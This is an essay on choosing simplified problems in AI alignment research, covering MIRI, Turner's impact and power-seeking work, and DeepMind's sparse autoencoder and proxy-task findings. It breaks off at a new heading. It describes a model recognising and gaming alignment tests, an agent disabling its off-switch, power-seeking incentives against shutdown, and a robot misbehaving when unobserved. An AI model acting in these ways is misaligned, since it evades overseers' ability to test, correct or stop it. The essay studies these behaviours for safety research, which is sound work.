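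Soares defends the approach with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person inside. His reason was that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from another. He wrongly concluded that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by working backwards from the end of every possible game. No computer could finish that search, and it took until 1997 for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Shannon's trees of possible moves gave programmers the concepts they needed. Faster machines would not have helped someone with only Poe's understanding of the problem.

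The chess story supports the claim that if we can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we are missing some idea. It doesn't show that finding the idea brings a practical solution close. Deep Blue took another 47 years of work, and chess has exact rules for who has won. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that practice has often come before theory, but they argue that some theory should come first where mistakes can kill people.

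### Whether unlimited computing power distorts the problem

In the comments under *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell suggested that vast computing power might make the problem harder. He argued that a machine with that much power would naturally predict far into the future, where possibilities multiply and it becomes almost impossible to define what is valuable across all of them. He noted that children start with a small model of the world and develop it together with their values. Soares replied that one can always leave extra computing power unused, which also follows from Wentworth's rule about relaxations.

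Another commenter improved the objection by arguing that assuming unlimited computing power might direct researchers' attention to the wrong place, even if it does not make the problem harder. The diamond puzzle about replacing one model with another comes from picturing a mind with a single true model of the world. A machine with limited resources would switch between several models of varying detail, and its designers would have to keep the concept of a carbon atom linked across all of them. The commenter expected that ordinary AI researchers would have to solve this anyway to build a capable system, and that experiments would help more than theory.

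Wentworth's rule doesn't answer this objection, because a relaxation can still lead people to work on a difficulty that the original problem does not have. Researchers could guard against this by restating the supposed difficulty for a machine with limited resources and checking whether it remains. In the diamond example, some difficulty remains, but the question and the best way to study it have changed.

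Cannell also doubted that exact theory was worth pursuing in a field that relies on approximations. Soares answered with the example of 1970s expert systems, which used large collections of improvised rules. He argued that their designers could have said nothing better was possible, but Judea Pearl and others then developed a mathematical theory of probabilistic reasoning that replaced a whole class of such rules. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks had done far more.

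Soares expected that a programmer from the future could explain how to make a machine model the world at several levels. He also considered that the programmer might have trained a big neural network for a long time without knowing how it models the world this way. The developers of today's language models are close to this second case. Their success is evidence that people can build capable systems without a theory of how they model the world, but it leaves open whether people can align them without one.

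### Minds with parts removed

Another worry is that some systems work differently once simplified. Benson-Tilsen argues that minds are to a significant extent holistic. Several parts of a mind may each be able to veto an action or a change to the mind itself, so a model that omits some of them can get the overall behaviour completely wrong. Suppose three parts must all approve before a mind acts, and each approves half the time, independently of the others. A researcher who studied only one part would predict that the mind acts half the time, when it actually acts one time in eight.

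In the same discussion, another participant noted that simplified models can be more complicated than complete ones. If a model lacks an essential part, researchers may have to invent elaborate explanations for behaviour that the missing part would easily explain. The participant added that it is hard to balance simplicity against completeness.

People successfully study many complicated systems in parts. Whether this works depends on how strongly the parts affect one another in the behaviour of interest, which researchers can sometimes test by restoring a missing part and checking whether their result changes. If minds were entirely holistic, no simplification of one would be safe, including the Jupiter-sized diamond-maker. Complete artificial agents would then be better subjects than isolated parts, even if they were much less capable than the systems researchers worry about.

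### Disagreement about the central difficulty

Applying the criterion requires knowing what makes the full problem hard, and alignment researchers disagree about this. Soares and Fallenstein emphasised goals about the world and formal understanding. Cannell thought developers could test safety long before a system became superintelligent, starting with a population of childlike AIs and carrying the safest designs forward as the AIs grew more capable. Other researchers put the central difficulty in supervising work that nobody can check, or in deception. Each researcher can choose an easier problem that keeps the difficulty they consider central, and accuse the others of avoiding the hard part. Soares later made a similar complaint about the "hard bits" of alignment.

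Researchers can still use the criterion if they state which difficulty they have in mind. Bowman and colleagues kept the knowledge gap between model and supervisor but had an answer key. Someone who thinks the knowledge gap is the main problem can reasonably treat their experiment as a stepping stone, while someone more worried about mistakes that no human could ever discover will learn less from it. Stating the difficulty doesn't settle which problem matters more, but it helps readers see whether a result bears on the one that concerns them.

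Researchers can also test the easier problem by trying known methods on it. If ordinary training from human ratings solves it, either the problem has lost the central difficulty or critics have underestimated the method. Mathematicians can usually tell which is true from the record of failed attempts on the original problem. In alignment, nobody has watched ordinary training fail on a system too capable for people to check, so the central difficulty is partly a prediction.

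## Whether there is a stated bridge back to the full problem

An easier problem can keep the central difficulty and still fail to help with the full problem, because nobody knows how to apply its solution there. The second criterion is therefore that researchers state a bridge back to the full problem, such as the remark about relative motion in Pólya's problem of the two ships.

The strongest bridge back to the full problem is a proved reduction, a theorem that shows how to turn any solution of the easier problem into a solution of the original. The next strongest is a bounded loss, where the solution gets worse when we carry it over, but a theorem limits how much. The weakest is a plausible but unproved argument that the solution should carry over. Most bridges in alignment research are of this last kind, though some are specific enough for an experiment to refute.

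### Vertex cover

Suppose a museum posts guards at the junctions of its corridors, and each guard can see along every corridor that meets there. The museum wants as few guards as possible, with a guard at one or both ends of every corridor. Computer scientists call this problem vertex cover. As with 3-SAT, no known method solves every large example quickly.

The relaxation allows fractions of a guard. The fractions at the two ends of each corridor must add up to at least 1, and the museum minimizes the total. Computers can solve this version quickly, even for very large buildings.

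When three junctions are joined in a triangle, each belongs to two of the three corridors, so adding up the three requirements counts every guard twice and gives at least 3. So at least 1.5 guards are needed, and placing half a guard at each junction achieves this. With whole guards the minimum is 2, since one guard always leaves the opposite corridor unwatched.

The relaxed solution can include half a guard, so it has to be converted into whole guards. One rule is to post a guard wherever the relaxed solution has at least a half, and nobody elsewhere. Every corridor is then watched, because the fractions at its two ends add up to at least 1 and so can't both be below a half. In the triangle, this rule posts 3 guards, one more than necessary.

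The rule at most doubles the fraction at any junction, so it posts at most twice the relaxed total. Oveis Gharan's *LP relaxation for Vertex Cover* shows that the relaxed total is never more than the true minimum, because the best arrangement of whole guards also satisfies the relaxed requirements. The course notes *Vertex Cover* combine these facts to guarantee that the rule posts at most twice the minimum number of guards. For the triangle, that would have allowed 4 guards.

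This guarantee depends on the particular problem. Suppose the museum instead wants to put statues at as many junctions as possible, but never at both ends of a corridor. If it has 100 junctions and a corridor between every two, it has room for only one statue. The relaxed version would put half a statue at every junction, for a total of 50. For guards in the same building, the relaxed total is also 50 and the true answer is 99. The relaxed answer is therefore off by a factor of about 2 for guards and 50 for statues, and the factor for statues would be larger in a bigger building. Both relaxations drop the requirement that the numbers be whole, but only the one for guards has a useful way back to the original problem.

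### Two histories of Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. For two centuries mathematicians mostly worked on one exponent at a time. Fermat proved the case n = 4, Leonhard Euler gave a proof for 3 with a gap that others could fill, Dirichlet and Legendre settled 5, and Gabriel Lamé settled 7. They only needed to settle 4 and the odd primes, because a solution for any other exponent above 2 would also give a solution for one of these. For example, a¹⁵ = (a³)⁵, so a solution for 15 would give one for 5. But there are infinitely many primes, and the proof for 5 didn't show how to prove the case for 7.

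In the mid-nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for all regular primes, which include every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. His methods became part of the foundation of modern number theory, but nobody has proved that there are infinitely many regular primes. By 1993, mathematicians had used computers to confirm the theorem for every exponent up to 4 million. That made Fermat's claim more credible, but it did not show how to get from a finite list of exponents to all of them.

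The other history starts in the 1950s with Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura, who were not working on Fermat's claim. Their ideas led to the conjecture that every elliptic curve (a type of equation in two variables) with rational coefficients is modular. Roughly, this means that a highly symmetric function gives the number of solutions the equation has in the arithmetic of remainders. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey considered the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), which could be written down if aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for some prime p of at least 5. Frey thought this curve was too strange to be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre stated precisely what had to be proved to confirm this, and Ken Ribet proved it in 1986.

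After Ribet's proof, anyone who proved the conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles began working on the conjecture when he heard about Ribet's result. He only needed to prove it for semistable curves, a narrower class that includes Frey's curve. He announced a proof for that class in 1993, and he and Richard Taylor repaired a serious gap in it the following year.

Wiles's problem was more ambitious than Fermat's in Pólya's sense, and many mathematicians thought it hopeless. But unlike the list of exponents, it came with a proof that success would establish Fermat's claim. This bridge ran in only one direction, so finding a semistable curve that wasn't modular would have left Fermat's claim open.

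### Attainable utility preservation

Alex Turner's work on side effects shows what a bridge in alignment research can look like. A robot told to fetch something may break a vase on the way because its instructions never mentioned vases. In 2018 Turner wanted to penalize an AI for large side effects without listing them, but he had convinced himself there was no clean way to do it. An AI that penalized itself for every broken vase would try to stop people from breaking vases, and one that penalized itself only for breakage that was its own fault might blackmail people into breaking vases in ways that didn't count as its fault.

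In *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, Turner describes how he got unstuck by granting himself one assumption after another. Infinite computing power didn't help, so he added a perfect model of the world, and then a complete mathematical description of human preferences. With that, the answer was almost trivial. An action has a negative impact if it reduces how well the AI *could* satisfy those preferences. Nobody has such a description, so he then dropped that assumption and tried penalizing any change in the AI's ability to pursue goals in general.

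A comment under the post says a key skill in AI safety is moving back and forth between asking whether we could solve a problem if we assumed something and asking whether we can assume it. Turner also advised keeping part of the difficulty when simplifying a problem.

He called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Its basic equation is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

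Here s is the agent's situation, a is an action it might take, and ∅ means doing nothing. R is the ordinary reward for the task, which the designers may have specified badly. Each i is an auxiliary goal that the agent isn't asked to pursue. Qᵢ is a Q-value, which measures how well an agent can achieve a goal if it takes a given action in a given situation (AXRP interview podcast, 2021). The sum adds up how much the action would change the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. λ sets how heavily this change counts against the reward.

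Suppose a robot earns 1 extra point by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase. The shortcut lowers the Q-value for one auxiliary goal, displaying the vase, from 10 to 0. It raises the Q-value for another, reaching the window, from 6 to 7 because it brings the robot closer. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute changes, which is 11. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 2.2 points, and the robot does better to take the longer route, assuming that route has a small penalty. If λ is 0.05, the penalty is only 0.55 points, and the robot breaks the vase.

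The equation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. In one of Turner's test worlds, an agent can disable its own off-switch. Staying on would make it better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage it from disabling the switch.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested the method in small grid worlds that covered five kinds of hazard, including irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person walking back and forth. Surprisingly, randomly generated auxiliary goals worked. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the agents earned their task reward and avoided side effects although nobody had specified what counted as one. This makes some sense, since an irreversible change affects the agent's prospects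 for many goals at once.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) then introduced test levels in a larger environment and warned that AUP would need further research before it could handle large, changing worlds. The levels use Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, persist or die by fixed rules, so a small disturbance can spread. An agent might have to destroy red patterns, for instance, with no instruction to spare the fragile green ones nearby. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), AUP agents completed the specified task and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. The experiments covered four tasks, and a single random auxiliary goal was enough.

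The bridge from small boards to large ones therefore held, at least on those four tasks, but the bridge from SafeLife to highly capable AI was much less complete. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three gaps in the original method. It requires someone to compute the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, provides no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. The paper replaces the Q-values with more general scores and adjusts λ during use, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is closer to the vertex-cover rule, where a theorem limits the loss. But a limit on the long-run rate provides little reassurance if a single failure could be catastrophic.

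Turner had noticed another gap while still working on impact measures. If people knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, they would all have to keep using the impact penalty. The first developer to weaken it too much or remove it could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

### Power-seeking and Turner's later judgement

While working out how to explain AUP, Turner wondered how the ability to achieve one goal affects the ability to achieve seemingly unrelated ones. Spending a lot on red dice, for example, helps a dice collector but makes it harder for them to become the world's best juggler. He thought this kind of connection explained much of AUP's success, but he didn't understand why it held. A related idea was already known as instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. Turner made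 no progress on the general case, so he studied tiny worlds that he could draw as a few situations joined by arrows, one for each available action.

Suppose one arrow leads to being switched off for good, and another leads to a room with doors to two other permanent outcomes. If we pick a goal at random, so that each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, the agent should enter the room two times out of three. With 99 outcomes behind the doors, it should do so 99 times out of 100. Turner and his co-workers eventually generalized this, proving that in worlds with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

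That theorem is about optimal behaviour, but trained AI systems are not optimal. A follow-up paper supplied part of the bridge by extending the results to a broader class of decision-makers. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points to another gap, which is that such results make substantial assumptions about the situations an agent will face. It argues that the results are more likely to predict behaviour if future agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. It also proves that not all the options an agent might face can be ranked by power.

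In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", though he still thought it was cool that one random goal could make an agent cautious. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He also wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. In 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, had advised him to put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt unready and kept proving theorems, which was more comfortable. Drawing the picture would have forced him to say where his results fitted into it, which is much of what a bridge back to the full problem requires.

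A commenter agreed with Turner about impact measures but defended the power-seeking work. Turner asked whether people might plausibly say one day that alignment might not have been solved without it. The commenter thought so, because others could use the theory to design systems without incentives to seek power. The commenter had also often shown the paper to machine-learning researchers to explain the danger. Turner granted that his way of asking could make almost any research look unimportant.

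By 2024 he had further doubts. He had expected advanced AI to come from robots and game-playing agents trained on rewards, but it had come from language models. A robot controlled by a language model would probably understand that a clean room shouldn't contain a broken vase, though it might still break one by accident. He also worried that his theorems treated reward as the agent's goal, and that readers might take them as forecasts about trained systems. The bridge had relied partly on an assumption about how AI would develop, which the grid worlds couldn't test.

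### The proxy-task test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by a Google DeepMind team in December 2025, proposes a test for bridges. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs, and it announced there that it was giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering such networks. It now chooses a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal on the way to safe AGI, and then a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal. The test is whether success on the proxy task would make the researchers believe they had made progress on the North Star, and if it wouldn't, they need a different task.

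The post's main example is Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0 per cent, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

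Here the North Star is to stop models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in one current model. The DeepMind team considered Sonnet 4.5 one of the best available stand-ins for future models. It also noted that the result could be misleading, because the subtraction might itself have disturbed concepts related to misalignment and so caused bad behaviour that the model would never have shown otherwise. The team doubted this but said researchers have to check for it.

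Even a good proxy can stop tracking the goal once people optimize for it. For example, the post says a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it ought to lie, could score very well and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends regularly checking for gaps between the proxy and the goal and changing the task when they appear, but it has no general method for noticing when a proxy has stopped working. It also thinks waiting is sometimes best. It considers deception important in models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words, but is too unsure what those models will look like to study it productively now.

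This test is more lenient than the vertex-cover guarantee because it depends on what researchers *would believe*. AUP might well have passed it in 2018, when Turner thought his equation had a good chance of solving the impact problem. The answer is more useful if researchers write it down with their reasons before they see the result, and if someone who doubts the approach agrees that success would change their mind. The test also helps reject measures that nobody can interpret. For example, the team used sparse autoencoders to split a network's activity into readable parts, but couldn't say what a somewhat lower error in them meant for safety.

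### Discoveries that nobody planned

Richard Ngo objected in a reply to the post that this kind of planning steers researchers away from important discoveries, because it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the greatest breakthroughs will matter. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing the theory, while considering only plans that would work within ten years. David Bau also answered the team in a talk he wrote up as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), where he compared interpretability today with Venetian glassmaking in the 17th century.

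The history of Fermat's Last Theorem partly supports Ngo. Taniyama and Shimura could not have justified their work as a route to Fermat, because Frey didn't see the connection until about 30 years later. But once Ribet had proved the connection, Wiles knew what to work on for the next eight years. People can make discoveries without a bridge and still need one to decide which discovery to pursue for a particular purpose.

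Google DeepMind's team had anticipated the objection and conceded that it might be right. The team wanted some of the field to follow pure curiosity, but thought researchers already did too much of this because they enjoy it. It also thought that persevering with a great idea is easier than identifying one. It allows exploratory projects to start without a proxy task if researchers look for one after a limited time. Lindsey's team similarly follows its curiosity first and mostly uses measurable tasks as a final check.

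Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample. We remember them because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often undirected research succeeds. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers.

Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that anyone who thinks such work can substantially reduce the risk should generally favour it. Ngo then clarified that he wanted more scientific work on alignment, as distinct from engineering and from work that mainly serves to persuade politicians. He wrote that one sign of scientific work is that if it works, we will know in advance. This comes close to requiring a very strong bridge. He and the DeepMind team disagree more about whether looking for a bridge early helps researchers find it than about whether they eventually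 need one.

One commenter suggested a compromise in which researchers could work without a proxy task if they explained both why one is hard to find and why they expect the investigation to be worthwhile anyway. Taniyama and Shimura did not need to give such an explanation for Fermat's Last Theorem, because they never claimed to be working on it. Researchers who present an easier problem as a step toward aligning more capable AI are making that kind of claim, so it is reasonable to ask them to state the bridge back to the full problem or explain why it is missing.

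## Whether there are conditions for stopping

Researchers can keep the central difficulty, explain plausibly how the easier problem connects to the full one, and still spend years on work that isn't helping. The third criterion is therefore that they decide in advance under what conditions they will stop or redirect the work.

An exit condition can be a time limit, a failed prediction or a success. The team whose crate-carrying robot cut across a wet floor whenever the camera was off could give itself three months to find a fix. It could predict that its fix will still work when ten numbers carry the camera signal instead of one, and agree to drop the fix if it doesn't. Or it could decide to move on to a language model once the robot takes the dry route in 95 runs out of 100.

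A stopping condition is much weaker if it is set after the work has begun. When an unplanned deadline arrives, some promising experiment is usually half finished, and another month seems short compared with the months already spent. After a failed prediction, someone can nearly always argue that the test was unfair. They may be right, but a test's fairness is easier to judge before anyone knows who will benefit. Success also gives researchers a reason to stay with the toy problem, because raising the robot's score from 95 to 99 is easier than starting again with a language model.

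### What sparse autoencoders do

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method meant to make a language model's internal computations readable. The team later lowered the priority of this work and has described in unusual detail how it reached that decision.

A language model represents each word or word fragment it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model stores more concepts than there are numbers in the list, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few at once.

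An SAE is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the approximation as

x ≈ x₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations and x₀ is a fixed starting point. Each dᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. There are many more features than numbers in x, but almost all of them should be zero for any given piece of text. Training chooses the features by minimizing

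‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the reconstruction on the right-hand side of the approximation. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, the second penalizes using features, and λ sets the balance.

Researchers don't choose in advance which concepts an SAE will learn. They interpret a feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most. For example, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature that responds to text about natural selection, mutations and adaptation.

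### The metric that improved

In its first progress update, the Google DeepMind team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Neither goal included a result that would count against the method.

The team mostly judged SAEs by how faithfully they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. To measure this, researchers replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. Suppose its prediction error is normally 2, rises to 10 if they replace the activations with zeros, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction adds 0.4 to the error, whereas the zeros add 8, so it has recovered 95 per cent of the loss.

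The April 2024 paper fixed a flaw in the training method: the penalty on features also makes an SAE underestimate how strongly they are present. If a feature should have a strength of 1 and λ is 1, training minimizes (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest when f is ½. The new design separated detecting which features were present from estimating their strength, and penalized only the detection. It needed half as many active features for comparable fidelity. By July, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) had presented a simpler design that gave each feature its own threshold and did at least as well as the earlier ones. In both papers, checks suggested that the features were about as easy to interpret as before.

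These were real improvements, but nobody could say what researchers could do with 97 per cent of the loss recovered that they couldn't do with 95 per cent. A perfect reconstruction from a few understandable features would have been extremely valuable, but nobody expected one. Researchers also had no list of the concepts a model really uses, so they couldn't check the features against it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks researchers care about.

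### The tests on useful tasks

The team then asked whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods could not. One task was to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The standard tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The team predicted that a probe using only a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

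In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the opposite. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets that included new jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. Probes using about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

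The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. With the original SAEs, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than ordinary probes on familiar prompts, but about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had apparently lost information that mattered for the task, even though the team had been improving reconstruction.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They used 113 datasets to test whether adding SAE probes to five standard probing methods would improve results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on fresh data. They picked SAE probes for 14 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

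Farrell and colleagues tried to make a small model forget hazardous biology. Whenever a relevant sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature became active, they forced it to a negative value. They compared this with an existing method, RMU, which retrains the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Both could remove a similar amount of knowledge, but the SAE method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. It appeared to do less damage than RMU to the model's ability to predict ordinary web text.

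Members of the DeepMind team co-wrote both papers, so the papers are not fully independent evidence. But the team had invested heavily in SAEs, which makes a bias against the method less likely.

### The decision and what remained

Smith and colleagues concluded that they should give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They suspected the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not think SAEs were useless.

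The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed part of the reasoning, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalise. He therefore saw the failed prediction as mostly evidence about whether simple, interpretable classifiers generalise better. Nanda replied that the experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. He said that several practical tests had failed, SAEs had shown other faults, and their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things. Smith and colleagues also admitted that, in hindsight, they were unsure whether an ideal SAE should have beaten a linear probe.

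The team had therefore made a prediction in advance but had not decided how much a failure would count. Marks's objection would have been more useful before the experiment, when the team could have chosen a task that both sides considered fair.

SAEs have remained useful for finding things researchers were not looking for. In the harmful-request experiment, one feature that separated the two sets of training prompts detected question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar flaws. The DeepMind team also credits SAEs with helping to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model, although Marks notes that a simple search of the training data also did well on that task.

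*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) reported a more favourable result on unlearning. When a feature linked to hazardous biology became active, the researchers set a feature associated with refusals to a large negative value. This cut a small model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 58.6 to 27.2 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. RMU cut it to 31.5 per cent. But the SAE method also lowered accuracy on general questions from 57.1 to 53.5 per cent, while RMU did not lower it. The SAE method scored slightly higher on a combined measure that the researchers devised, at 0.82 to 0.81. They tested one model and acknowledged that differences in the texts used to set up the two methods may have slightly favoured theirs.

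That result weakens one of the negative findings but doesn't show that SAEs are generally better. Smith and colleagues had said they might return to SAE research if they found an especially important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the method's main faults.

### Two weeks and one extension

The DeepMind team now sets a time limit on exploratory work before starting it. It aims to see signs within two weeks that a direction is working. At the two-week mark, the researchers check in, preferably with someone from outside the project, and look for a proxy task that fits what they have found. If they can't find one but want to continue, they may give themselves one extension of fixed length.

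The team calls two weeks aggressive and accepts longer periods where experiments are slow, as in research on new network designs. Its rule is less explicit about what to do after a success, when a team might keep working on a task that has become easy.

### How MIRI's agent-foundations work ended

MIRI's agent-foundations programme, which studied problems that would be hard even in a much simpler world, ended differently. MIRI says it began focusing on this work in 2013 and shifted to more engineering-heavy alignment research between 2017 and 2020. By 2024 its top priority was public communication and policy. MIRI explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had become increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development.

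At that point MIRI was still supporting technical research, but it later announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, who lost his job in the change, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of that year.

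An employee had earlier explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought the research was producing results too slowly for the time available. These are reasons to stop, but none is a result or date that MIRI set at the start. They are also weak evidence of whether the problems were good stepping stones. One MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, still describes the team as "a slam dunk at the time", while a critic could cite the same history as evidence of a dead end.

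If MIRI had announced in 2013 that it would change direction unless, within five years, some result helped explain a system people could build, both sides would have had something definite to argue about, and the researchers would have had more warning.

### Lakatos's test

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a whole line of research, or "research programme". He thought it was normal for researchers to protect a programme's core assumptions by adjusting other assumptions when predictions fail. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

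Astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had calculated. He later tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit with another unknown planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever confirmed. The two proposals looked equally reasonable when he made them, and astronomers could tell which was right only by searching for the planets.

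The SAE work includes both kinds of adjustment. After the first disappointing results, the DeepMind team suspected that its SAEs had missed concepts specific to chat because they had not been trained on real chat conversations. That explanation predicted that such training would help, and it did, though not enough. The team also suggested that harmful intent might not be a basic concept inside the model. This may be true, but until someone uses it to make a successful prediction, it only protects the method from criticism.

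Lakatos's test is harder to apply to agent foundations, which was largely mathematical. MIRI's 2016 work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, showed that a single requirement implied many other properties researchers wanted. That resembles the unexpected success Lakatos looked for. The programme did much less to predict how the AI systems that followed would behave.

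### Ideas that took decades

The main objection to exit conditions is that they would have made researchers abandon some of the best ideas in science. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not compute some elementary functions, and interest collapsed. An effective way to train networks with several layers became widely known in 1986, and neural networks became the dominant method for image recognition only after 2012. A funder with a five-year limit would have given up several times, and a two-week limit would have been far too short.

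One reply is that a time limit can apply to an approach and leave the problem open. The DeepMind team suggests choosing a difficult problem, trying one approach for two weeks, and trying another if the first fails. This helps with quick experiments, but not with a single approach that needs ten years of preparation.

Researchers who set conditions for stopping can also set conditions for returning. By the 1970s researchers knew that networks with more layers could avoid the limits Minsky and Papert had proved, but they lacked a good way to train them. Someone who left the field could have resolved to come back when such a method appeared, and would have returned in the 1980s. In the 1990s networks were reading handwritten digits on bank cheques, so there was practical evidence for the idea well before 2012. Returning takes effort, however, because teams disperse and lose skills they never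 wrote down.

A field can also keep a few people on an idea that most have abandoned. Lakatos thought it could be rational to stay with a degenerating research programme, provided its members were honest about its record. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that the test then has no force, because anyone allowed to wait can always wait a little longer. Setting a time limit solves this problem, but the limit is somewhat arbitrary.

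Alignment may also have less time than neural networks had. If AI systems too capable for people to check arrive within a few years, an approach that matures in 2060 will come too late to help with them. MIRI's leaders reasoned similarly. But this argument depends on a forecast, and a field that abandoned all its slow approaches would have little to fall back on if the forecast were wrong.

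## Toy settings as counterexamples and as evidence that a method works

Suppose the team with the crate-carrying robot claims that hiding the camera signal will *always* stop an AI system from behaving differently when nobody is watching. A critic adds a lamp to the board that shines whenever the camera is on. The robot can see the lamp, so it goes back to cutting across the wet floor when the lamp is dark. This one small board is enough to show that the team's claim is false.

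Suppose there is no critic, and the team tries its method on a hundred more boards and succeeds every time. This wouldn't prove the claim, even for boards. If the camera signal was a single number on all hundred, the team has more or less run the same test a hundred times and learned very little about language models.

The critic's argument has two premises:

1. If the method works on every system, it works on this board.
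2. It doesn't work on this board.

It follows that the method doesn't work on every system. The team's argument has the same first premise, but its second premise is that the method *does* work on this board, which implies nothing about any other system. To reach a conclusion about powerful AI, the team would need a further premise, that the board and the powerful system are alike in everything the method depends on. No number of successes on boards can establish this, because it is partly a claim about the powerful system.

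The critic's premises can also be wrong. The first premise is true only if the team's claim applies to the board, and the second assumes that the critic applied the method properly. Researchers rarely claim that a method always works. If they claim only that it will probably work on the next decade's systems, a failure on a toy is evidence against that claim but doesn't refute it. How much the failure counts depends on why the method failed.

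### Christiano's failure stories

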